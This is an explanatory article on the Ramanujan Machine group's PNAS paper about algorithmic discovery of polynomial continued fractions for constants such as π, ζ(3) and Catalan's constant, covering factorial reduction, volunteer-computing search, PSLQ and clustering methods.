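# The Ramanujan Machine's PNAS paper on computer-assisted discovery in number theory

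## What the paper is and the mathematics it uses

Mathematical constants are fixed numbers, such as π and e, that recur across many branches of mathematics. People have collected formulas for them for centuries, mostly one at a time and by hand. In *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants*, Elimelech, David and colleagues (2023) used thousands of volunteers' computers to search for one type of formula, the polynomial continued fraction, and found hundreds of new ones. Formulas for the same constant resembled each other, and from these resemblances the team worked out a structure they call the conservative matrix field, a grid of matrices that yields endless formulas for a constant and links some constants to others.

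The paper has nine authors. Rotem Elimelech is the first author and Ido Kaminer is the corresponding author. The other seven are Wolfgang Berndt, Ofir David, Carlos De la Cruz Mengual, Yaron Hadad, Rotem Kalisch, Michael Shalyt and Mark Silberstein. They are a team from the Ramanujan Machine, a research group at the Technion (the Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa). The group is named after Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs. It had already published an automated formula search in *Nature* in 2021. Elimelech and colleagues posted the first version of the paper as a preprint on 22 August 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in June 2024, in volume 121, issue 25.

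Elimelech and Kaminer told the news site Phys.org that Berndt started as one of the community contributors and became so involved that he joined the core team. The program at the centre of the paper is a search that applies a fixed numerical test to one candidate after another. It is not a trained model, although Phys.org headlined its article *Merging AI and human efforts to tackle complex mathematical problems* and the preprint's main subject listing is artificial intelligence.

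Readers looking for an April 2026 PNAS paper on number theory with UC Berkeley authors most likely want this one, because no such paper has come to light and the description of it matches the 2024 coverage of the Technion work almost phrase for phrase. Berkeley does appear in the Technion paper, as the B in BOINC, the volunteer-computing software that distributed the search.

### Rational and irrational numbers

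A rational number can be written as a quotient of two whole numbers, like 3/4 or 22/7. Its decimal expansion either stops or falls into a repeating cycle. An irrational number cannot be written this way, and its decimal expansion never stops or falls into a repeating cycle.

Most numbers are irrational, and mathematicians tend to assume that any particular number is too unless they see a reason to think otherwise. Quanta Magazine describes proofs of irrationality as rare over the centuries. Leonhard Euler proved that e is irrational in the 1700s, and Johann Lambert proved the same of π. Calculating more decimals can't prove that a number is irrational, because a fraction with a large enough denominator can match any finite string of digits. Litt (2026), in *Irrationality and Differential Equations*, writes that the basic questions in this area are very elementary, and that the few known proofs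 have a "somewhat magical flavor".

### The constants

Seven constants matter for what follows.

| Constant | One way to define it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π | circumference of a circle divided by its diameter | 3.14159… |
| e | 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … | 2.71828… |
| ln 2 | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | 0.69314… |
| ζ(3) | 1/1³ + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … | 1.20205… |
| ζ(5) | 1/1⁵ + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … | 1.03692… |
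| Catalan's constant, G | 1/1² − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² + … | 0.91596… |
| Gompertz constant | area under e^(−x)/(1+x) from x = 0 to infinity | 0.59634… |

Raising e to the power ln 2 gives 2. Lambert showed that e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational, so ln 2 must be irrational, because 2 is rational. Euler encountered the Gompertz constant, the least familiar of the seven, when he looked for a sensible value to assign to the sum 1 − 1! + 2! − 3! + …, which does not converge in the ordinary sense.

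ζ(3) and ζ(5) are values of the Riemann zeta function, which at a whole number s above 1 is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n. The even values are well understood. Euler showed that ζ(2) = π²/6, and that every other even value is likewise a rational number times a power of π. Nobody has found a comparable expression for the odd values. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that ζ(3) is irrational, and when Elimelech and colleagues wrote their paper that was the only odd value anyone had settled. They listed the other odd values as open, along with Catalan's constant and the Gompertz constant.

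That list is now out of date. In September 2026, Fauzan proved that ζ(5) is irrational, in a paper of that title. Within a week, Moritz Firsching had posted a version of the argument in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon. In October, Hyman's *The Irrationality of ζ(5)* (2026) gave a version for another proof checker, Isabelle.

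Two proofs that Catalan's constant, G, is irrational were posted in September 2026. The first, dated 3 September, is Sun's *Catalan's constant is irrational* (2026). *A note on a recent claimed proof of the irrationality of Catalan's constant* (2026) shows that its final estimate omits a contribution from the prime 2, so the argument as written has a gap. The second is by OpenAI, in a preprint dated 24 September that *New Directions in Irrationality* (2026) cites. In October, *A Diophantine generalization of Fourier's irrationality trick* (2026) still treated the question as unsettled. Frank Calegari, Vesselin Dimitrov and Yunqing Tang had shown in 2024 that a closely related number, 1/1² − 1/2² + 1/4² − 1/5² + …, is irrational. It is the same kind of alternating sum as G, with the multiples of 3 left out. That sum is the central example in Litt's survey.

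### What a formula is good for

Every constant in the table already has a formula, so it is fair to ask why anyone would want hundreds more. Speed is part of the answer. The series for ζ(3) converges slowly, and Apéry used this expression instead:

```
6/ζ(3) = 5 − 1/(117 − 64/(535 − …))
```

Cutting off the continued fraction after the 5 gives an estimate of 6/5, or 1.2, for ζ(3). Keeping one more level makes the right-hand side 5 − 1/117 = 584/117, so ζ(3) ≈ 702/584 ≈ 1.2020548, which is off by about two millionths. Summing the series takes nearly five hundred terms to get as close.

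Fast formulas can also prove irrationality. Suppose a number L equals the fraction a/b. Then any other fraction p/q lies at least 1/(bq) away from L, because the difference between the two is a nonzero whole number divided by bq. So if infinitely many different fractions p/q approach L so quickly that their distance from it eventually falls below 1/(bq) for every possible b, L must be irrational. Apéry's fractions do this for ζ(3). Finding fractions close enough to L for the size of their denominators is hard, and most formulas fail to produce them even when they converge quickly.

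Some formulas also reveal unexpected connections, such as Euler's ζ(2) = π²/6, which relates a sum over the whole numbers to the geometry of the circle. Elimelech and colleagues describe such discoveries as sporadic and the product of strong intuition. Their larger ambition is to find an order among the constants that would make these connections less surprising.

### Continued fractions and their convergents

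Apéry's expression is a continued fraction, that is, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. The general shape is

```
a(0) + b(1)/(a(1) + b(2)/(a(2) + b(3)/(a(3) + …)))
```

In a simple continued fraction, all the b's equal 1 and the a's are whole numbers. Every irrational number has exactly one such expansion. For π it begins 3 + 1/(7 + 1/(15 + 1/(1 + …))), and nobody has found a pattern in the sequence 3, 7, 15, 1, ….

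In a *polynomial* continued fraction, a(n) and b(n) are polynomials in n with whole-number coefficients. In Apéry's case, a(n) = 17(n³ + (n+1)³) − 12(2n+1) and b(n) = −n⁶. Putting n = 0, 1 and 2 into a(n) gives back 5, 117 and 535. A few coefficients therefore determine the whole infinite fraction. However, one constant can have a great many polynomial continued fractions.

A simpler one will serve as the running example. Take a(n) = 2n + 1 and b(n) = n²:

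```
4/π = 1 + 1/(3 + 4/(5 + 9/(7 + 16/(9 + …))))
```

This is a classical formula. It comes from the continued fraction for the arctangent function, evaluated at 1, where the arctangent is π/4.

Cutting a continued fraction off after n steps leaves an ordinary fraction p(n)/q(n), the nth convergent. One could compute each convergent from the bottom up, but then every extra level would mean starting again. A recurrence avoids that:

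```
p(n) = a(n)·p(n−1) + b(n)·p(n−2)
q(n) = a(n)·q(n−1) + b(n)·q(n−2)
```

The starting values are p(−1) = 1, p(0) = a(0), q(−1) = 0 and q(0) = 1. (The entry with index −1 is not a convergent. It is there to get the recurrence going.)

If the rule holds up to step n, it also holds at step n+1. Adding one more level to the continued fraction replaces a(n) with a(n) + b(n+1)/a(n+1). Making that replacement in the formula for p(n) and multiplying by a(n+1) to clear the small fraction gives a(n+1)·p(n) + b(n+1)·p(n−1), which is the rule's formula for p(n+1). The same steps work for q, and the extra factor a(n+1) cancels in the ratio p/q.

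For the running example the first step gives p(1) = 3·1 + 1·1 = 4 and q(1) = 3·1 + 1·0 = 3. The next gives p(2) = 5·4 + 4·1 = 24 and q(2) = 5·3 + 4·1 = 19. Continuing to n = 5:

| n | a(n) | b(n) | p(n)/q(n) | Decimal value | Difference from 4/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1/1 | 1.000000 | −0.273240 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1.333333 | +0.060094 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 24/19 | 1.263158 | −0.010082 |
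| 3 | 7 | 9 | 204/160 | 1.275000 | +0.001760 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 2220/1744 | 1.272936 | −0.000304 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 | 29520/23184 | 1.273292 | +0.000052 |

The convergents are alternately below and above 4/π. Dividing 4 by the last one gives 3.14146 as an estimate of π. The table shows the fractions as the recurrence produces them, before any cancelling. Some of them simplify a good deal. For example, 29520/23184 equals 205/161. The authors call this kind of shrinkage factorial reduction, and their search looks for it.

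### The same recurrence as a product of matrices

A 2×2 matrix can hold two neighbouring convergents at once, with one in each column. Multiplying it by a second matrix, built from a(n) and b(n), moves everything forward by one step:

```
[ p(n−2)  p(n−1) ]   [ 0  b(n) ]   [ p(n−1)  p(n) ]
[ q(n−2)  q(n−1) ] · [ 1  a(n) ] = [ q(n−1)  q(n) ]
```

The old right-hand column slides over to the left. The new right-hand column is b(n) times the old left one plus a(n) times the old right one, which is the recurrence again. In the running example, the step from n = 1 to n = 2 looks like this:

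```
[ 1  4 ]   [ 0  4 ]   [ 4  24 ]
[ 1  3 ] · [ 1  5 ] = [ 3  19 ]
```

A continued fraction is then a starting matrix multiplied by an infinite sequence of step matrices. This notation lets one picture a formula as a walk, with one matrix for each step. The conservative matrix field came from that picture.

The matrix form also shows how fast the convergents close in. Every 2×2 matrix has a determinant, the product of its top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two, and the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. Each step matrix has determinant −b(n). The starting matrix has determinant 1. So, up to sign, p(n−1)·q(n) − p(n)·q(n−1) equals b(1)·b(2)·…·b(n), and dividing by q(n)·q(n−1) gives the gap between neighbouring convergents:

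```
gap = b(1)·b(2)·…·b(n) / (q(n)·q(n−1))
```

For n = 2 in the example this is (1·4)/(19·3) = 4/57, which is indeed 4/3 − 24/19.

For large n, the recurrence in the example is close to q(n) = 2n·q(n−1) + n²·q(n−2). If each q is roughly xn times the one before, then x² = 2x + 1, and the positive solution is x = 1 + √2. Each further step multiplies the numerator of the gap formula by about n² and the denominator by about x²n². The gap therefore shrinks by a factor that approaches x² = 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, and the error shrinks at the same rate. The last two errors in the table already differ by a factor of 5.8. Each step adds roughly three quarters of a correct decimal digit.

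### Many formulas for one constant

Other continued fractions for 4/π do much worse. The oldest, which William Brouncker found in the seventeenth century, has a(0) = 1, every later a(n) equal to 2, and b(n) = (2n−1)²:

```
4/π = 1 + 1/(2 + 9/(2 + 25/(2 + …)))
```

The first convergents of Brouncker's fraction are 1, 3/2 and 15/13. Their reciprocals, 1, 2/3 and 13/15, are the first running totals of the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, which converges to π/4. Brouncker's fraction is that series in another form and converges just as slowly. After five steps, its estimate of π is 2.976. Euler gave a general method for turning infinite sums into continued fractions, so a collection of continued fractions also includes many classical series.

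Elimelech and colleagues print Brouncker's formula next to two more recent ones for π. One of these came from the Ramanujan Machine's earlier work:

```
π = 2 + 4/(3 + (1·3)/(5 + (2·4)/(7 + (3·5)/(9 + …))))
```

From the 3 onward, its entries are a(n) = 2n + 3 and b(n) = n(n+2), not far from the 2n + 1 and n² of the running example. Similarities like this made the researchers wonder whether a common structure lay behind all the formulas for a given constant. Similar entries don't guarantee a formula for the same constant, though. The entries a(n) = 2n + 2 and b(n) = −n² look at least as close to the running example, but their limit is 1 divided by the Gompertz constant and does not involve π.

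The paper uses "a formula for π" in a slightly loose sense. The running example has the limit 4/π, Apéry's fraction has the limit 6/ζ(3), and one of the paper's new formulas has the limit 72/(72ζ(2) − 115). The authors accept any limit of the form (c₀ + c₁η)/(c₂ + c₃η), where η is the constant and the c's are integers, provided the expression depends on η. Simple algebra still recovers η from the limit, and the limit is rational exactly when η is.

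The researchers chose polynomial continued fractions partly because the class also covers trigonometric functions, Bessel functions and many others, and partly because they suit a computer. Since the coefficients are whole numbers, a program can work through all the candidates up to a given size in order, and the recurrence lets it evaluate each one with little computation. Evaluation produces only a decimal number, so a person or a further test still has to pick out the few candidates whose limits are related to a known constant.

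## Searching for candidate formulas

The hard part of the search is deciding which candidates to keep, and the Ramanujan Machine group has changed its test for this several times since 2019. Its early programs checked whether a continued fraction matched a particular constant. The program in the PNAS paper measures how much the convergents simplify, without using the limit.

### Matching digits

The group's first method appeared in a preprint by Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), *The Ramanujan Machine*, which became the *Nature* paper of 2021. The user picks a constant, say π, and the program looks for equations of the form

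```
(c₀ + c₁π)/(c₂ + c₃π) = a(0) + b(1)/(a(1) + b(2)/(a(2) + …))
```

The algorithm computes one side of the candidate formula for every choice of coefficients within some range and stores each result in a hash table, using its first ten digits as the key. A hash table can find an entry by its key almost at once, however many entries it holds. The algorithm then computes the other side, one candidate at a time, and looks up each value in the table. This method is called "meet in the middle".

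The table saves a lot of work. Suppose every coefficient is an integer from −10 to 10, which gives 21 possible values. The left side has four coefficients, so it has 21⁴ = 194,481 versions. If a(n) has degree 1 and b(n) has degree 2, the right side has five coefficients and 21⁵ = 4,084,101 versions. Comparing every pair would take nearly 800 billion comparisons. With the table, the program evaluates each version once, for about 4.3 million evaluations in all. In general, for lists of sizes M and N, the table replaces M × N comparisons with M + N evaluations, but the computer has to store one of the lists.

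With 800 billion pairs to compare, chance alone would produce dozens of ten-digit matches, so the program checks each match again. In the version that Elimelech and colleagues describe, the program first calculates every continued fraction to depth 30. It then recalculates any match to depth 10,000 and compares 100 digits. Raayoni and colleagues tested their formulas to as many as 2,000 digits. They estimated that in a search of a billion candidates, the probability of an accidental match to more than 50 digits is below 10⁻⁴⁰. A match that passes these checks is still an unproven conjecture.

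This simple method rediscovered the running example for 4/π and found new formulas for e, π², ζ(3) and Catalan's constant. The same paper describes a second method based on gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. A formula needs whole-number coefficients and a mismatch of exactly zero, which gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee. The method therefore starts from hundreds of points, pushes them apart, and finally pulls them towards whole numbers. It also found the running example. A later method, in *Automated Search for Conjectures on Mathematical Constants using Analysis of Integer Sequences* (2022), allows only +1 and −1 as values of b(n), so a constant has just one expansion for a given pattern of signs. The program looks for regularities in the expansion's whole-number entries using a variant of the Berlekamp–Massey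 algorithm, which finds the shortest linear recurrence that generates a sequence.

All of these methods require choosing the constant in advance. If a continued fraction converges to an expression involving both ζ(2) and ζ(3), a search for ζ(3) alone will miss it. Allowing a second constant on the left side adds two coefficients, one in the numerator and one in the denominator, which increases the number of versions from 194,481 to about 86 million. Each further constant multiplies the number by another 441.

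Slow convergence is another obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues mention a formula for ζ(3) that gives only 11 correct digits after 100,000 terms, so a first pass at depth 30 would miss it.

The method is also awkward to share among many computers, because each one needs a copy of the table. If the organisers divide the work by constant, every computer evaluates the same continued fractions. This mattered to the group because the 2019 preprint already included a plan to run the search on volunteers' idle computers, with leaderboard credit for anyone whose computer found a new formula.

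### Common factors in the convergents

The new test came from a pattern in the formulas the group had already collected. The running example shows this pattern on a small scale, since the greatest common divisors of numerator and denominator in its first six convergents, before any cancelling, are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 144.

Now replace b(n) = n² by n² + 1 and leave a(n) alone. The convergents become 1/1, 5/3, 30/20, 260/170, 2850/1870 and 38110/24990, with greatest common divisors 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10. It looks as if the first fraction simplifies more and more while the second has stalled, but six terms are too few to tell. At n = 7 the altered fraction has a common factor of 1,300, and the running example is still at 144. The difference emerges only later:

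| n | Common factor, b(n) = n² | Reduced denominator | Common factor, b(n) = n² + 1 | Reduced denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 | 161 | 10 | 2,499 |
| 7 | 144 | 45,824 | 1,300 | 5,508 |
| 10 | 5,760 | 13,685,944 | 2,600 | 33,077,138 |
| 15 | 3,628,800 | 777,910,878,208 | 442,000 | 6,998,017,543,736 |
| 20 | 1,165,933,440,000 | 424,253,555,933,184 | 8,331,700,000 | 65,200,697,336,136,335 |

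At n = 20, both denominators have 27 digits before common factors are cancelled. Afterwards, the running example's denominator has 15 digits and the altered fraction's has 17. By n = 100, the counts are roughly 90 and 120. Both fractions converge at the same rate because their recurrences are nearly identical for large n, but the altered one needs increasingly larger numbers to reach the same accuracy.

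The determinant formula for the gap between neighbouring convergents explains part of the difference. It implies that any prime dividing both p(n) and q(n) also divides the product b(1)·b(2)·…·b(n). When b(n) = n², that product is divisible by every prime up to n, so any of them may cancel. In the altered fraction, b(n) = n² + 1, which is never divisible by 3, 7, 11, 19 or any other prime that is one less than a multiple of 4, so those primes can never cancel.

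In factorial reduction, p(n) and q(n) grow like n! or a power of it, but after their common factors are cancelled, they grow only exponentially, like sⁿ for some fixed number s. In the running example, s is below 10, so in the long run the reduced denominator gains less than one digit per step. To test a candidate without knowing its limit, a program computes the convergents, divides out the common factors and checks whether the reduced numbers grow exponentially or factorially.

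### Why this property is a useful signal

The evidence is mostly experimental. Ben David, Nimri and colleagues (2021) named the property factorial reduction in *On the Connection Between Irrationality Measures and Polynomial Continued Fractions*. They tested all the continued fractions the Ramanujan Machine had found up to then, along with many from other sources, and reported factorial reduction in every one that converged to a well-known constant, although it is rare in continued fractions picked at random. The earlier search had not favoured fractions with this property, so its method can't account for the pattern.

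Elimelech and colleagues then checked formulas from several centuries of mathematical literature and found the same thing. They also varied the coefficients of Apéry's continued fraction for ζ(3). Of the fractions they compared, only Apéry's had factorial reduction.

For some formulas, the reason for the cancellation is easy to see. The convergents of Brouncker's continued fraction for 4/π are the reciprocals of the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …. The recurrence produces numerators equal to 1·3·5·…·(2n+1), which grow factorially. But each partial sum can be written over the least common denominator of its terms, which grows only exponentially, so the extra factor has to cancel from the convergent's numerator and denominator. The same reasoning covers many other continued fractions that come from sums.

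A theorem also shows that a "balanced" continued fraction can prove irrationality only if it has factorial reduction. Ben David and colleagues concentrate on these fractions, in which b(n) has twice the degree of a(n), as in the running example and in Apéry's formula. In the cases that matter here, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. A proof that the limit is irrational requires the error to become small compared with 1 divided by the denominator. This soon becomes impossible if the denominator grows factorially, because its reciprocal shrinks much faster than the error. Most formulas with factorial reduction still prove nothing about irrationality.

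From their numerical tests, the same authors conjectured that a continued fraction can have factorial reduction only if b(n) factors into two polynomials of equal degree with rational coefficients. For example, n² factors as n times n, and 8n² − 2 factors as 2(2n + 1)(2n − 1) and gives factorial reduction when paired with a(n) = 7n + 3. They found no a(n) that works with n² + 1, which has no such factors. They also conjectured that each suitable b(n) has at least one infinite family of partners a(n), so finding one partner should lead to many more.

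The claim that formulas for known constants always have factorial reduction does need a restriction. Take this one from the tables of Raayoni and colleagues:

```
(e + 1)/(e − 1) = 2 + 1/(6 + 1/(10 + 1/(14 + …)))
```

Here every b(n) is 1, so the product of the b's is 1 and no common factor is possible. The denominators grow factorially, and no cancellation reduces them. This formula for e is valid and converges faster than any of the formulas for π above, but it isn't balanced and fails the test.

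Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their search relies on a conjecture. They have not proved that continued fractions for well-known constants tend to have factorial reduction, or that a fraction with factorial reduction will involve a well-known constant. The program uses the property only to choose which candidates to examine further, and a separate numerical check follows. If the conjecture is wrong, the search will miss some formulas and waste time on some useless candidates, but the conjecture won't cause it to accept a false formula.

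### Running the search on volunteers' computers

The group calls its program the Distributed Factorial Reduction algorithm. Researchers first choose a family of polynomials and a range for its coefficients. A server splits this space into chunks small enough for a home computer and sends them to volunteers through BOINC. Each volunteer's machine computes the convergents of every candidate in its chunk and reports any case of factorial reduction. The group's own computers repeat the test on each reported case. They then use PSLQ, a standard algorithm for finding whole-number relations, to check whether the limit is related to a known constant. The group also keeps the unmatched cases, since a longer list of constants or a better algorithm might identify them later.

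This arrangement solves the work-sharing problem that digit matching had. Volunteers don't need a table of constants, and their machines don't need to communicate. Each continued fraction belongs to one chunk, so no one recalculates it for another constant.

The space is still far too big to search blindly. One target was ζ(5), for which the group looked at polynomials a(n) of degree 5 and b(n) of degree 10. Together these have 17 coefficients. If each runs from −10 to 10, there are 21¹⁷ candidates, or about 3 × 10²². That is out of reach even for thousands of computers, so the researchers used their existing formulas to decide where to look. For ζ(5) they restricted the search to

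```
a(n) = c₅·(n⁵ + (n+1)⁵) + c₃·(n³ + (n+1)³) + c₁·(2n+1)
b(n) = −B·n¹⁰
```

This leaves four whole numbers to choose instead of seventeen. The pattern comes from formulas for smaller constants. Apéry's continued fraction follows it at degree 3, with coefficients 17 and −12 and B = 1. The running example fits at degree 1, with B = −1, because 2n + 1 = n + (n+1). Human judgement therefore narrowed the search a great deal before any volunteer's computer started work.

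The group first ran the program on Zeus, a Technion cluster, and the BOINC version has been online since October 2021. When Elimelech and colleagues wrote their paper, this version was running on more than 5,000 computers, and over 1,000 volunteers had taken part. The authors describe it as the largest computational experiment on formulas for mathematical constants. They report hundreds of new continued fractions for well-known constants and credit the BOINC community with a large part of the whole project's "thousands of new formulas".

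One of the results is for Catalan's constant, G:

```
1/(2G) = 1 − 2/(7 − 32/(19 − 162/(37 − …)))
```

In this formula, a(n) = 3n² + 3n + 1 and b(n) = −2n⁴. Other formulas involve several constants, and a digit search would have had to guess the right combination. For example, with c₅ = 1, c₃ = 6, c₁ = 0 and B = 1, the degree-5 family above has the limit 2/(2ζ(5) + 6ζ(3) − 9). Another formula combines ζ(3) with π³, and the authors say that existing algorithms could not have found it.

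### Missed formulas and false hits

The search can find only formulas in the families that the researchers choose. It never tests a formula whose coefficients are slightly too large or whose polynomials have a different shape. The test also excludes every formula without factorial reduction, including the one for e above and the one for cot(1), the cotangent of one radian. The formula for cot(1) has a(n) = 2n + 1 and b(n) = −1, so the b's again multiply to 1 or −1 and nothing cancels.

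False hits look different under the two methods. In digit matching, a false hit is a continued fraction whose limit happens to agree with a constant for only a few digits. These are common. In a collection of about 1.5 million continued fractions with small coefficients, the group later found several whose limits were within 0.00001 of cot(1) but had no connection to it. Even a formula that is right to 1,000 digits and wrong in the next one doesn't point towards a correct formula, so a program can't improve it step by step.

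Stopping too early when testing for factorial reduction can lead to errors. Anyone comparing the two fractions in the table at n = 7 would have chosen the wrong one, though more computation fixes this. A harder case is a continued fraction that has factorial reduction but matches no known constant. In the degree-5 search, c₅ = 8, c₃ = −15, c₁ = 9 and B = 64 give a limit of 1.20426…, and PSLQ found no combination of zeta values that fits. Two close relatives, with limits of 2.45174… and 22.8410…, also have no known formula. The authors expect all three to involve constants of the same kind as ζ(5), because the polynomials look so similar.

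### Grouping formulas by how they converge

By 2024 the group was using the behaviour of the convergents in a more elaborate way. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Formulas for Mathematical Constants*, Shalyt, Seligmann and colleagues (2024) measured several features of each continued fraction and used a clustering program to sort the fractions into groups. "Unsupervised" means that nobody defines the groups in advance.

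The researchers took all nonzero polynomials a(n) and b(n) of degree at most 2 with integer coefficients from −5 to 5. That gives 11³ − 1 = 1,330 choices for each, and 1,330² = 1,768,900 continued fractions. After they removed those that don't converge, 1,543,926 remained. For each one, they measured how quickly the error shrinks, how quickly the reduced denominator grows, and how accurate the approximations are relative to the size of their denominators.

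Measuring an error normally requires the limit, which is unknown for most of these fractions. The authors avoid this by comparing the nth convergent with the one at depth 2n. If the fraction converges reasonably fast, the deeper convergent is so much more accurate that it can stand in for the limit. They fitted both the errors and the reduced denominators to curves of the form

```
(n!)^η · e^(γn) · n^β
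```

If η is close to zero for the denominators, no factorial growth remains after cancelling, which means factorial reduction has occurred. The new method replaces the earlier yes-or-no test for this with several measurements, including η.

The factorial growth of the reduced denominator turned out to be the most informative feature. The researchers compared features using the Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower when a feature sorts the data into tight, well-separated groups. On a random sample of 25,000 continued fractions, factorial growth scored 0.13, while the numerical value of the limit, which the digit-matching method relied on, scored 67.23. Two fractions for the same constant can have very different limits, such as 4/π and π + 3, yet approach them in much the same way.

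To label the groups, the authors used 126 known formulas as anchors. When all the anchors in a group involve the same constant, the program tests a random selection of the group's other members with PSLQ. If they match that constant, the program labels the whole group with it. This produced 441 new conjectures, all but a dozen of them for e², π, e and √17. Some are known formulas in a different form, and the authors proved others. In the published run, the groups for e and e² were still mixed because the authors stopped the program after two rounds to keep the picture simple.

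In another part of the work, the authors picked out a promising group about 5,000 times smaller than the original collection and ran PSLQ on that alone. The group contained formulas for π and ln 2 in a checkerboard pattern, which they extended to an infinite family:

```
a(n) = i + 2j + 1        b(n) = n² + (i + k)·n
```

Here i and j are any whole numbers from 0 upwards. The limit should involve π if k = 1 and ln 2 if k = 0. Setting i, j and k all to 0 gives a(n) = 1 and b(n) = n², a classical continued fraction for 1/ln 2. Changing k to 1 gives the entries of a formula for π that Thomas Pickett and Ann Coleman published in 2008. Most members of the family converge very slowly and give poor approximations for the size of their denominators. A search that kept only good formulas would have discarded them and missed the pattern.

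This method mainly complements the distributed search. It relaxes the all-or-nothing filter, which led to the discovery of the formula for cot(1). But measuring a single fraction could take almost two seconds on one processor core, and each round of measurements took about eight and a half hours on a 64-core cluster. That is manageable for the 1.8 million candidates of degree 2, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the degree, so a complete survey at degree 5 is still infeasible. The researchers also tested their groups on a sample of fractions with a(n) of degree up to 3 and b(n) of degree up to 4. Some fell into the right groups and yielded new formulas, while others didn't fit any group.

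The main difficulty is still recognizing which known constant, if any, a continued fraction's limit is related to. According to Shalyt and colleagues' measurements, 913,056 of the continued fractions in the collection converge fast enough to prove their limits irrational, but most of those limits have no known connection to any named constant. Continued fractions that converge to some irrational number are easy to find, and those that converge quickly are no more likely than others to have a limit related to π.

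### Searching by direction

By 2026 the group was also searching within conservative matrix fields. Each straight walk across a field's grid produces a formula, so a program can stay in one grid and try new directions instead of new polynomials.

*New Directions in Irrationality* proves that, under suitable conditions on convergence, the grid and the starting point determine the constant, and the direction affects only the sequence of fractions that approaches it. The search therefore has a target constant, as in the 2021 method, but doesn't need to match digits, because every direction that meets the conditions leads to the same known limit. The program can instead look for the direction that gives the best approximations. It can also skip many duplicates, because doubling each stride only leaves out every other fraction, and shifting the starting point by whole grid steps gives an equivalent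 set of formulas.

The group also used this approach for the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten research-level problems in number theory that it ran in the summer of 2026 to test how well AI systems can prove formulas. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), most of the formulas came from exploring directions in matrix fields with the group's software package, ramanujantools.

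Someone has to supply a grid before this kind of search can start. The group built its first grids from families of continued fractions that the distributed search had found.

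## Identifying the constant and proving the formula

When the distributed search produces a hit, the group knows the limit only as a decimal number, such as 2.8074549931…, and uses PSLQ to look for a mathematical constant related to it. A match does not prove the formula, and most of the example formulas that Elimelech and colleagues printed were still unproved when they wrote the paper.

### How PSLQ finds a relation

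PSLQ takes a list of real numbers and looks for an integer relation, which is a weighted sum of those numbers that equals zero, with integer weights that are not all zero. For two numbers, Euclid's algorithm is enough. With 1.75 and 0.5, for example, subtracting 0.5 three times from 1.75 leaves 0.25, and subtracting 0.25 twice from 0.5 leaves zero. Working backwards gives 7 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.75 = 0.

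PSLQ extends this idea to longer lists. It keeps replacing the numbers with smaller whole-number combinations of them, until one combination is zero to within a preset tolerance. With three or more numbers, each step allows many subtractions, and PSLQ uses a matrix factorization (the "LQ" in its name) to choose among them.

To compare a limit v with a constant η, the program gives PSLQ the four numbers 1, η, −v and −vη. If the answer is c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, then c₀ + c₁η − c₂v − c₃vη = 0, which rearranges to

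```
v = (c₀ + c₁η)/(c₂ + c₃η)
```

Digit matching used the same form, but PSLQ needs no table because it works out all four coefficients from the digits of v.

Here is an example with numbers. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) lists this continued fraction among the machine's discoveries:

```
v = 3 − (1·1)/(6 − (2·3)/(9 − (3·5)/(12 − (4·7)/(15 − …))))
```

The error roughly halves with each step, so forty steps give about twelve digits. To ten decimals, v = 2.8074549931. With π as the candidate constant, the input and output are:

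| Input | 1 | π = 3.1415926536 | −v = −2.8074549931 | −vπ = −8.8198799816 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 0 | −8 | 3 |

The weighted sum is 4 + 22.4596399448 − 26.4596399448, which is zero to ten decimal places. This gives the conjecture v = 4/(3π − 8), which now has a proof.

Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer (2024) explain in *The Ramanujan Library* that PSLQ will find a relation for almost any list of real numbers if one exists and the input has enough digits. A run that finds no relation still rules out every relation whose whole-number coefficients are below a certain size. But a relation that PSLQ returns is guaranteed only to the precision of the input, so it could fail at the next digit.

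The value v must be accurate to more digits than the coefficients contain in total, so four two-digit coefficients require well over eight digits. The group trusts only the digits of v that agree at two different depths, and leaves a safety margin.

PSLQ can test only the constants on its list. To look for a formula involving both ζ(2) and ζ(3), the list needs six entries: 1, ζ(2), ζ(3), and each of these multiplied by −v. An extended list of this kind led to

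```
1/(ζ(3) − ζ(2) + 1) = 2 − 2/(13 − 96/(44 − …))
```

where a(n) = n³ + (n+1)³ + (n+1)² and b(n) = −n⁵(n+1). Each added constant makes the run slower and increases the number of digits it needs.

Using PSLQ on continued fractions was not new. In *Some conjectural continued fractions*, Baruchel had computed millions of random ones and matched their values against databases of constants. He too published the results as conjectures. The Technion group added factorial reduction as a way to decide which fractions were worth testing.

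### Ruling out coincidences

With large enough coefficients, a formula containing any constant can match any number to any finite precision. Elimelech and colleagues give the example (314157 + e)/100000, which differs from π by less than 0.00001 but is plainly false as a formula for π. It uses twelve digits of whole numbers to reproduce about six digits of π, and e contributes almost nothing.

A count shows how easily this happens. For one constant x, there are 201⁴, or about 1.6 billion, expressions of the form (a + bx)/(c + dx) with integer coefficients between −100 and 100. Many are duplicates, since multiplying all four coefficients by the same number doesn't change the value, but about 750 million different values remain. Most lie between −10 and 10, and near 1 the average gap between neighbours is less than a hundred-millionth. Even a number typed at random in that region will therefore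 match some expression to about nine digits. But 750 million values cover only a tiny share of fifty-digit decimals, so a fifty-digit match is almost certainly not an accident.

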